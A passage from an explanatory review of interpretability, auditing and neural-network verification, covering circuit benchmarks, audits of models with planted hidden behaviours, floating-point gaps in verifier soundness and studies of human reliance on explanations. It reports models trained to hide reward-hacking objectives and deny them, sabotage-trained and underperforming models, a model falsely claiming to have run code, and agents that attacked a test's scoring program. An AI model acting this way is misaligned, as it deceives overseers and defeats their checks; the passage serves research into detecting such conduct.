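Here m measures how much higher the model rates the right answer than the contrasting prompt's answer, N is the whole network, C is the circuit running alone, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. If m is 4 for the whole network, −4 with everything replaced and 2 for the circuit, then f = 6/8 = 0.75. One of the benchmark's two scores is the average gap between f and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best. Random circuits score about 0.7, while the best methods score between 0.00 and 0.18, depending on the model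 and task.

Taking activations from a real prompt at least partly avoids the grey-pixel problem, because the model would produce each of these values. The combination of values from the two prompts may still be unusual.

The two measures can give conflicting results. A slow method called activation patching replaces each connection's signal in turn and measures the exact effect. It had the best score on GPT-2 for the sentence task, at 0.02, but on the model with the planted circuit it scored 0.28, worse than random. Mueller and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the uneven results. They ran the method on fewer examples because of the computation it requires, and testing connections one at a time can miss effects that depend on several together.

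Another part of the benchmark tests whether a tool can find where a model stores a piece of information, such as the carried 1 in an addition. The tester gives the model 17 + 25 and replaces the activations that the tool identified as the carry with those from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the tool has found the right place, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The best tool produced the expected answer 65% of the time in Llama's best layer, and results for Gemma 2 2B were at chance. Nobody built a carry into these models, so the failures may mean that the tools missed it or that the models add some other way, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to. Across the tasks, sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons.

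Few outsiders have competed on the benchmark so far. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports three teams in the contest to find circuits and one in the contest to locate information. The teams improved on earlier scores, partly by combining several methods.

### Hidden behaviours for auditors to find

An auditor usually wants to know whether a model has a bad habit, not which connections produce it. In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could find such a habit. They used a model trained to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the program that scores answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found the objective, and that sparse autoencoders were among the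 tools that helped.

People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built auditing agents, language models that run the investigation themselves. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

AuditBench is a larger, repeatable version of this exercise. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. All were then trained not to admit to it. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and, in most runs, use one extra tool. It made ten guesses about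 the behaviour at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat) | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Letting the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
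| Reports from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only need to query the model. Without the helper model that wrote varied prompts, they did no better than chat. Tools that read or change activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. With the harsher training, which also penalised confessions, the investigator did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone.

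A tool can make an investigator perform worse by giving it false leads. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigating agent wasted effort on them. In other cases the tool found the evidence but the agent ignored it. For a model that cheated on impossible coding tasks, an autoencoder's output indicated programming problems with set input and output formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. AuditBench therefore measures the tool and the agent together, and a more capable agent than Haiku might get more from the same output.

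A single case can also make a tool look better than it is. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, but an activation oracle reached 14 and two of the query tools each reached 15.

Chat may do well here because many of the models show their behaviour in ordinary replies. To control for this, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to make yes/no decisions from ten fields, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of them, much like the loan model. A third learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to cite a false rule about other fields. A separate language model then received ten decisions and the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest.

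When the models gave true explanations of their decisions, those explanations worked at least as well as any tool that analysed the models' internals. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based scores raised prediction accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates activations into words, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that gradients tracked which fields affected the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected which fields were in the prompt and what they contained.

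This is a modest gain in an easy setting, but questioning the models also has limits. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which investigators who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

### From planted behaviour to ordinary training

A planted behaviour is probably easier to find than one that arose by itself. Developers usually add it by briefly training the model on a single topic, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small, readable part of the model's activations.

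A "model organism" is a model trained to have a particular fault so that researchers can study it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusting each so that versions of the same quirk appeared about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks with four tools, including activation oracles and the Jacobian lens.

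The same tool could succeed on one version of a model and fail on another that behaved almost identically. No ranking of the training methods held across all quirks and tools. However, quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers worked them into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a fault would arise in practice. They were usually much harder to detect in a second model that had learned the quirk by imitating the first model's answers. A high detection rate on one set of planted behaviours may therefore depend more on how the developers planted them than on how good the tool is.

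Planting a behaviour can also damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a good test model should show the planted behaviour reliably, keep its general abilities, and have natural-looking reasoning and activations. All six earlier projects in its comparison measured the behaviour, but only one fully measured whether the activations still looked natural. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also measures tools by how much they help an investigator, says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

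Anthropic has tested its whole pre-release audit on planted cases. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. The result supports the claim that the audit would catch open sabotage by a current Claude model. It does not show whether the audit would catch concealed sabotage, because the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did.

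There is some direct evidence on natural behaviours. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model on examples of a suspected behaviour, letting only a small share of its trainable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should learn it faster than one that doesn't. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model, although the researchers had selected those seven because they showed their planted behaviour clearly.

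They then tried it on Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. Nobody had planted this behaviour, and another group's large automated search had already found prompts that trigger it. When only 5% of the trainable parameters were free to change, the model's score for false claims was 64% of its score when all of them were free. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the search had not found. The method also found expressions of distress in Gemma 3 27B that normally appear only after several turns of conversation.

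Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour, and they have not compared it with other tools in a realistic audit. The method also requires examples of the behaviour, so an auditor can use it only to look for faults that somebody has already thought of.

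## Why can a proof or explanation fail for the system in use?

A proof or explanation can be correct about a model and still wrong about the system that people use. Most verifiers and logic-based explainers treat a model as a function over the real numbers, but computers round the results of their calculations. The system also includes other software that prepares the model's inputs and acts on its outputs. The verifiers and explainers themselves can have bugs.

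### Rounding and the order of addition

Most networks run in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, the 32-bit format that the main machine-learning libraries normally use, can store every whole number up to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million), but just above that only the even ones. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ therefore has no effect:

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0 in single precision

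2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 1 in double precision (64 bits)

The order of the operations matters too. In single precision, 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

Units in a large network add up hundreds or thousands of products, and the software adds them in whatever order is fastest. That order can depend on the processor, the numerical library and the batch size, which is the number of inputs the computer processes together. On parallel hardware it can change from one run to the next. The resulting differences in the sums are usually tiny, but they can change the network's answer when two classes have almost the same score.

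Rounding can also break properties that look obvious on paper. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), never falls as x rises. In single precision, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. Even if a bank had proved in exact arithmetic that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score, a network with SoftSign units could still break the rule by a tiny amount.

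### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two meanings of "sound". A theoretically sound verifier is right about the network in exact arithmetic. A practically sound verifier is right about every output that the deployed network could produce. If f(x) is the predicted class's lead over another class, the two claims are:

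theoretical: f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the range

practical: z ≥ 0 for every x in the range that the computer can store, and every result z that the deployed network could produce for x

Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, so the exact result must lie inside. Szász and colleagues prove that this does not make a verifier practically sound when the order of addition can vary.

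The sum 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ illustrates the problem in single precision. Adding from left to right requires no rounding, so the verifier's interval contains only the exact answer, 2. A computer that starts with 2²⁴ and adds each 1 separately before subtracting 2²⁴ gets 0, which is outside the interval. The example uses only addition and subtraction of constants, so any network that adds numbers has the same problem. The more refined bounds that leading verifiers use don't help, because for a plain sum of constants they amount to interval calculations.

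If the deployed network always adds numbers in one known order, a verifier can get practically sound bounds by using the same order. Otherwise, the verifier has to find the order that gives the most extreme result. Szász and colleagues prove that adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always produce the lowest result, and they suspect that finding the most extreme order is NP-hard.

They also built versions of a handwritten-digit classifier that behaved differently depending on where they ran. Most of these classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in some settings and 0.11% in others. For one version, changing the batch size from 1 to 10 on the same software and type of processor was enough to switch between the two. The researchers then tested the networks with eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, a forerunner of the competition winner α,β-CROWN. All eight detected the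 hidden behaviour in the easiest version, but each missed it in at least two others.

Every verifier missed two of the versions. One never misbehaved in any of the eight settings the researchers tried, and would do so only under an order of addition that is possible in principle. The researchers argue that a verifier should still catch it, since nobody can list every order a complex system might use. A manufacturer that controls its own hardware could reasonably disagree. The other version is harder to dismiss, because switching between ordinary 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic was enough to make it misbehave.

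### Ordinary networks and doctored ones

Those networks were designed to deceive. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether rounding also undermines guarantees for networks that nobody has tampered with. The method under test certifies that no change of size ε or less will alter a classification. It does so if, for every rival class,

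m > L · ε

Here m is the predicted class's lead over the rival, and L is a limit on how fast that lead can change with the input. The check takes milliseconds, and Murray cites recent work applying this kind of certification to models with billions of parameters.

L usually overstates how sensitive the network is, and this slack may absorb rounding errors. Murray tested this on three small image classifiers running in single precision. The certifier used exact arithmetic and formally verified code, but it still issued false certificates for all three classifiers. These were only for changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far smaller than the 0.141 to 0.3 that users would normally certify. At those normal sizes, Murray's search found no test image whose certificate was false because of rounding.

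The result changed when Murray altered the weights to magnify the rounding errors about a million times. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the search found a nearby image that the network classified differently. After a similar alteration to a classifier of small colour photographs, the search refuted 7.9% of the certificates. The search can miss cases, so the true figures may be higher.

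Single-precision rounding may therefore pose little risk to someone who trusts the people who trained the network, at least for small classifiers like these. If the weights come from an untrusted supplier, a proof in exact arithmetic is much weaker evidence. Lower precision also increases the risk. Murray found false certificates in a 16-bit format for changes of 0.0004 to 0.009, thousands of times larger than before. Some specialised processors use formats with only 8 bits.

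### Proofs that account for rounding

Murray's remedy is to add an allowance for rounding to the check:

m > L · ε + δ

δ limits the effect of rounding for every input within ε of the original. Suppose the lead is 2.0, L is 5 and ε is 0.3. The original check passes, because 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. If rounding could account for another 0.6, the new check fails and the certifier gives no guarantee. Simply choosing a larger L would not work, since rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are.

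A certifier that allows for rounding errors issues fewer certificates. Murray found that the loss was small on every model except the one for colour photographs, where measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of the lost certificates. ERAN, an older public tool that also allows for rounding, certified almost nothing on four of five image classifiers in its standard form. Murray also tried a modified version of ERAN that allowed for too little rounding, and even that lost most of its certificates on three of the classifiers. Murray's certifier was more than ten times faster, but it handles only fully connected networks with ReLU units. A proof assistant has checked the theory behind it, but the program that issues the certificates is unverified Python.

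Software-level verification covers more of what actually runs. An engineer writes the network as a C program, and a tool for checking conventional software analyses it using the computer's rounding rules. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 examples, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the examples and an incorrect one on 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Functions such as tanh can also return slightly different values in different versions of C's mathematical library. Giving the tools explicit code for these functions did not visibly improve their results.

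Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a whole multiple of some small step, such as 0.001, so additions are exact in any order unless a total becomes too large for the format. Szász and colleagues mention it as a possible route to practically sound verification, because the rounding error has a known limit. The developer must first convert the network, which can reduce its accuracy, and then verify the converted version.

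A developer can also keep the hardware, software and order of operations constant, and have the verifier match them exactly. Szász and colleagues expect that practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions of this sort. That might suit an aircraft, whose computers rarely change, but a cloud service that moves work between different processors would lose much of its flexibility.

### Wrong verdicts in the 2025 competition

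Verifiers can also be wrong because of errors in their code. Kaulen and colleagues used two rules to count incorrect verdicts in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2025, including claims of a violation without a valid counterexample. The strict rule required a counterexample to violate the property on the organisers' own machine, while the lenient rule let it fall short of a violation by up to 0.000001.

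| Verifier | Incorrect or unsupported, strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told the participants that the organisers added the lenient rule because the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. This problem had not come up in earlier competitions.

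All the extra errors under the lenient rule are verdicts that a property holds. The rule treated one tool's near-violation as a counterexample, so other tools' proofs of that property were counted as wrong. Some of those proofs may be correct in exact arithmetic, with the true output just within the limit. About 29% of SobolBox's verdicts were counted as wrong under this rule, compared with 0.7% of NeuralSAT's. SobolBox's developer never claimed that the tool was sound.

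Neither count includes every error. The organisers can catch a false report of a violation because the tool has to supply a counterexample, and they run the network on it. A wrong proof is discovered only if somebody finds a counterexample, and perhaps no tool can find one on the hardest queries. If none does, the wrong proof earns full points.

Benchmarks with known answers address this. The competition included 100 networks built from logic puzzles, and the person who built them knew which 50 contained a violation. SoundnessBench (2024) applies the idea to networks that look more like ordinary classifiers. Its developers trained the networks to violate certain properties, with counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. A verifier that reports a proof of one of these properties must be wrong, and the benchmark exposed bugs in established verifiers.

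### Bugs in a logic-based explainer

PyXAI explains decision trees and tree ensembles by working from the model itself. Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues say in *PyXAI* that this ensures faithful explanations. That is true if the code implements the method correctly. In *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (2025), Xuanxiang Huang, Yacine Izza and colleagues checked PyXAI's output and reported numerous errors. In the rarer and more serious cases, an abductive explanation did not guarantee the prediction. Far more often, the explanation did guarantee it but included a feature they considered unnecessary.

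PyXAI's developers admitted one bug and disputed the rest in their reply, *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*. PyXAI did not properly apply the tie-break rule when equal numbers of trees in a random forest voted for each class, so in those cases it explained a slightly different model from the one in use. The developers have fixed this and think such ties would be rarer in forests with more trees.

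Most of the other discrepancies, they argue, come from a different definition of an explanation. In their example, a model returns "yes" for anyone aged over 5 who is either not over 30 or has not had a certain vaccine. For an unvaccinated person aged 25, the definition in the critics' paper gives one abductive explanation, which is that the age is 25. PyXAI works with the conditions inside the trees instead, and returns two:

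- over 5 and not over 30
- over 5 and not vaccinated

The second answer is wrong by the first definition because it includes the vaccine, which makes no difference at age 25. But it covers all unvaccinated people over 5, which a doctor may find more useful. The two sides describe different properties of the same model, so much of the reported error rate doesn't measure bugs.

PyXAI treats "over 5" and "over 30" as separate yes/no conditions, so it needs extra rules to exclude the impossible case of someone who is over 30 but not over 5. Its developers say that the incorrect contrastive explanations in the paper's examples disappear when PyXAI uses these rules. Someone who runs the software without them can therefore get a wrong explanation, even though the developers promise correct ones.

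### Proofs that another program can check

Marques-Silva writes that formal guarantees matter only if somebody can check the explainers for bugs. One way to do that is to have the tool produce a certificate, a record of its proof that a much simpler program can check. Users then need to trust the checker but not the tool.

A counterexample is its own certificate, since anyone can run the network on it. Certifying that no counterexample exists takes more work. For example, the proof that the loan network refuses everyone without steady income uses score = s − h, s = 0 and h ≥ 0 to rule out a score above 0.5. Its certificate would list the constraints to combine and the number by which to multiply each one. The checker multiplies the constraints, adds them and confirms that the result is impossible. Such a list exists for any set of linear constraints that cannot all hold. If the verifier had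 to split the problem into 1,024 branches, the certificate needs 1,024 lists and a record showing that the branches cover every case, so certificates for hard problems can become very large.

The same approach works for explanations. Applicant B has a steady income, no past default and no guarantor, and the explanation for B's approval is {income, no default}. The certificate for this explanation would contain a proof that these two facts guarantee approval, along with two refused applicants, one who differs from B only in lacking a steady income and one who differs only in having a past default. The refused applicants show that neither fact can be dropped from the explanation.

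SAT solvers already routinely produce proofs that can be checked. For neural-network verifiers, Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring such proofs only as a longer-term goal for the competition. Marques-Silva cites some work on certifying explainers.

Certificates do not help if the tool has the wrong description of the model. If PyXAI had issued a certificate based on its faulty tie-break rule, a checker using the same rule would have accepted it. The certifier that Murray tested used exact arithmetic and formally verified code, but its certificates were still false for the network as it ran. The checker therefore has to use the same file and arithmetic as the deployed system.

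### When other software shapes the decision

An explanation can describe the model perfectly and still be wrong about the decision. Suppose the bank's system receives an application with the income field blank. The model needs a value, so an earlier program enters "yes" if most people in the applicant's postcode have a steady income, and "no" otherwise.

Applicant C has a steady income, no past default and no guarantor, but left the income field blank. The program fills in "no" because most people in C's postcode have no steady income, and the model refuses the loan. A logic-based explainer finds that the value "no" for steady income guarantees a refusal. This is correct about the model but wrong as an explanation of the decision, since C does have a steady income and was refused because of the blank field and the postcode.

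The deployed system computes

decision = κ(p(a))

where a is the application as C submitted it, p is the program that fills in missing values, and κ is the model. The explainer analysed κ alone. If it analyses both steps together, C's only abductive explanation is {income field blank, postcode}. C can act on that by filling in the form.

The same rule could hide discrimination from an audit. Postcode is not one of the model's features, so SHAP gives it no score, and a verifier could prove that the model's output never depends on it. But two applicants with blank income fields can get different decisions even if their records differ only in postcode.

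Thresholds applied to a model's output cause similar problems. The loan network never gives an applicant without steady income a score above 0, so the bank refuses them all at the usual threshold of 0.5. If a manager lowered the threshold to −0.5 to approve more loans, applicants with no steady income but a clean record, who score 0, would be approved, even though the model and the proof about its score had not changed. Recording the proved limit (here, a score of at most 0) along with the verdict is therefore safer, because whoever changes the threshold can see which values keep the guarantee.

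### Model updates and new kinds of applicant

A proof applies to one set of weights. Retraining a network changes the function it computes, and so does compressing it to run on a cheaper processor. A property that held before may no longer hold, so the bank would have to run the verifier again. Keeping a digital fingerprint of the verified file at least lets the bank check that the file in use is the one it verified.

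A proof that covers every input in a range still holds when new kinds of applicant appear, although more of them may fall outside that range. A result based on a sample can become false when the mix of applicants changes. Suppose the model breaks some rule for 0.01% of salaried applicants and 0.4% of self-employed ones. If 10% of applicants are self-employed, the overall rate is about 0.05%, and a tester could correctly report that it is below 0.1%. If an advertising campaign then raises the self-employed share to half, the overall rate rises to about 0.2%, twice the reported limit, even though the model hasn't changed. SHAP scores also need recalculating if their background data is supposed to represent current applicants.

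### Language models behind an interface

Many applications give a language model extra material to work from. In retrieval, a search program selects documents and adds them to the prompt. If a bank's chatbot quotes an old interest rate because the search returned last year's price list, the model may have read the list correctly. An attribution graph could show how the model copied the rate from the list, but an investigator would need the search program's log to find out why it chose that list. A model that calls tools, such as a credit-records service, also bases its later steps on what the tools return, so any guarantee about the whole task would have to cover every reply the tools could give.

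Customers usually have only black-box access to a commercial model, through the provider's interface, and may be unable to confirm that the same model answered today and yesterday. The provider can change the model, a filter or the standing instructions while the product keeps its name. Methods that only need queries cover all these parts of the system, but their results describe the version that was running at the time. Answers to identical queries can also vary, partly because the provider's computers group requests into different batches, which changes how they round numbers. Someone who uses queries to compute feature scores should first repeat the same query several times to measure this variation, because a change in the output means little if it is no larger.

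### What an agent was trying to do

People often want to know what agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks using software tools, were trying to achieve. METR faced this question in its August 2026 investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. METR examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and reported that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It concluded that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by finding out how the test's scoring program worked, and less by stealing the answers.

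This kind of evidence supports only tentative conclusions about motive. Written reasoning can leave out what influenced a model, and so can messages between agents, because the same models write them. Actions are harder to misreport, but the same action can serve several purposes. If the reasoning, messages and actions all suggest the same motive, the conclusion is more credible than it would be from the reasoning alone. An experiment could test it more directly by telling the agents at the start how the scoring program works. If they wanted to find that out, the behaviour should become much less common.

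## Do explanations improve the decisions of the people who see them?

On average, people who see an explanation with a model's output make only slightly better decisions than people who see the output alone. In several medical and question-answering trials, explanations did not help people reject wrong outputs, and in one trial they made it harder.

### Accuracy, over-reliance and trust

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who see a model's output and an explanation with people who see only the output. A comparison with people who have no model mostly measures how useful the model is.

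Researchers also need to know what people do when the model is wrong. Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that people accept:

over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

Average accuracy can hide the fact that explanations lead people to accept more of a model's mistakes. Suppose a bank's model is right about 80 of 100 loan applications, and a clerk makes the final decision. Without explanations, the clerk accepts 80% of the right outputs and 60% of the wrong ones, which gives 64 + 8 = 72 correct decisions. With explanations, the clerk accepts 90% of the right outputs and 80% of the wrong ones, which gives 72 + 4 = 76. Accuracy rises, but the clerk catches only 4 of the model's 20 mistakes instead of 8. If the model were right only half the time, the same acceptance rates would give 60 correct decisions without explanations and 55 with them.

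Professionals over-rely on software too, even when it gives no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Many studies measure something easier than decision quality, such as trust, satisfaction or how well people feel they understand the model. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who found heat maps understandable and trustworthy, but it didn't test whether the heat maps improved their diagnoses. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat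 screening* did measure accuracy, but it used only cases in which the advice was correct, so people who simply trusted the advice more would have scored higher.

### The average over many studies

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 27 articles. Its comparison of model outputs with and without explanations covers 7,706 participants. Those who saw explanations scored on average 0.09 standard deviations higher than those who saw only the outputs. The standard deviation describes how much individual scores vary. If it were 10 percentage points on a test, explanations would add 0.9 percentage points to the average score.

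Even that estimate may be too high, because the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in those with a low risk. A model with explanations had an effect of 0.52 compared with no decision support, so most of the benefit seems to come from the model's output.

The analysis covers only accuracy in classification tasks and doesn't separate out cases where the model was wrong. A small average effect could therefore hide a gain in accuracy when the model was right and a loss when it was wrong.

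### Clinicians and a biased model

In a 2023 *JAMA* trial, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the effect of explanations when a model is wrong. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician first assessed two patients unaided, then six with a model's predictions, three of them from a deliberately biased version. Half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

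| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians' unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The biased model lowered it by about 11 points, and explanations recovered about 2 of those, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial doesn't rule out a benefit of up to 7 points or a further loss of almost 3. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

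Heat maps added little to accuracy in a smaller study of 35 neurosurgeons, who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models give reasons in fluent prose, which is easier to read than a heat map. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictitious model called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The explanations gave reasons to think the answer was correct, but were not presented as descriptions of how the model had reached it.

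| What participants saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. For a model that is right 80% of the time, these figures imply that explanations would raise overall accuracy from about 58% to 66%, but people would catch fewer of the model's errors. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so over-reliance may be lower on easier questions.

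Experts might be better at spotting bad reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases. One group worked alone, while the others saw only GPT-4's diagnosis, its diagnosis with a chain of thought, or its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications. The chain-of-thought group was 7.2 percentage points more accurate than the group that saw only the diagnosis.

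Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support for their conclusion that seeing GPT-4's chain of thought helped radiologists recognise its errors. Radiologists who saw the chain of thought followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses, compared with 25.0% to 30.6% for those who saw only the diagnosis. GPT-4 also got 16 of the 20 diagnoses right when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 15 when it didn't. A statistical model that adjusted for this difference still favoured the chain of thought, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists in the study.

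*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise found no sign that explanations help people recover from a wrong prediction. When the prediction was wrong, participants' accuracy was 33.67% both before and after they saw the explanation, though the sample was small.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

These results may arise because people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent. Theta's explanations got an average rating of 5.51 out of 7 for how well they justified wrong answers and 5.52 for right answers. When the model was wrong, adding an explanation cut the share of people likely to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

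*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for chains of thought that researchers had altered to include errors. People's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, and many who missed an error still reported high trust.

An explanation does not seem to increase over-reliance just by being present, since the clinicians who saw explanations of the biased model did no worse than those who saw only its predictions. The effect may depend on how convincing the explanation looks to its reader.

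### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an output against the benefit of getting the answer right. On this view, an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task unaided.

They tested this with mazes in which participants had to decide which of four exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its path highlighted, and the path to a wrong exit always went through a wall. In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance on the AI in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares. It made no clear difference in small mazes, which people can solve quickly by themselves, or in medium-sized mazes, where the researchers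 had expected a benefit.

Further experiments changed the cost and the benefit separately:

- When the AI described its path in words ("left, up, right, up"), over-reliance was about the same as with no explanation. The words contained the same information as the highlighting but took more effort to check.
- When the path turned blue after going through a wall, none of the 15 participants in that group accepted a wrong suggestion.
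- When each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

This account has the best experimental support, because the researchers changed one factor at a time and over-reliance mostly changed as predicted. However, the task is artificial. A path through a wall is obviously wrong, but the SHAP scores for a mistaken loan decision look much like those for a correct one.

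Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the model's answer. They looked for "complementary performance", in which a person and a model together do better than either alone. Of the 29 experiments they list, five used explanations that allowed verification, and all five found complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people also achieved it with just the model's output and confidence score. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results had been published, so knowing the results could have influenced the classification.

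Their argument suggests a limit on how much any explanation can help the loan clerk. Nobody can check in advance whether an applicant will repay. But if the explanation for a refusal is "no steady income" and the applicant's payslips show a steady income, the clerk can see that the model received the wrong input. The explanation would not help the clerk catch a bad rule in the model.

The experiment with Theta also fits this account. Participants could use sources to check an answer, and sources were the only addition that clearly improved accuracy when the model was wrong. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the benefit. Contradictions in an explanation take little effort to notice, and when the model was wrong, accuracy was 30.3% with self-contradictory explanations and 16.7% with consistent ones. However, only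 three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so those questions may have differed in other ways.

The two accounts are compatible. Someone who can't easily check an answer may judge it by how confident and detailed the explanation sounds.

### Were researchers testing the wrong kind of explanation?

Most of the experiments that Fok and Weld list used feature scores or highlighted words, so another kind of explanation might work better. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments by Valerie Chen and colleagues, one on income data and one on short biographies. Only explanations that showed similar past cases improved people's overall performance. On the income data, people who saw feature scores did worse than people who saw no explanation.

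Haag's larger comparison does not confirm this advantage. The effect was 0.11 for feature scores, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and the differences were not statistically significant. The estimate for examples is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.27, so examples may still work well for some tasks.

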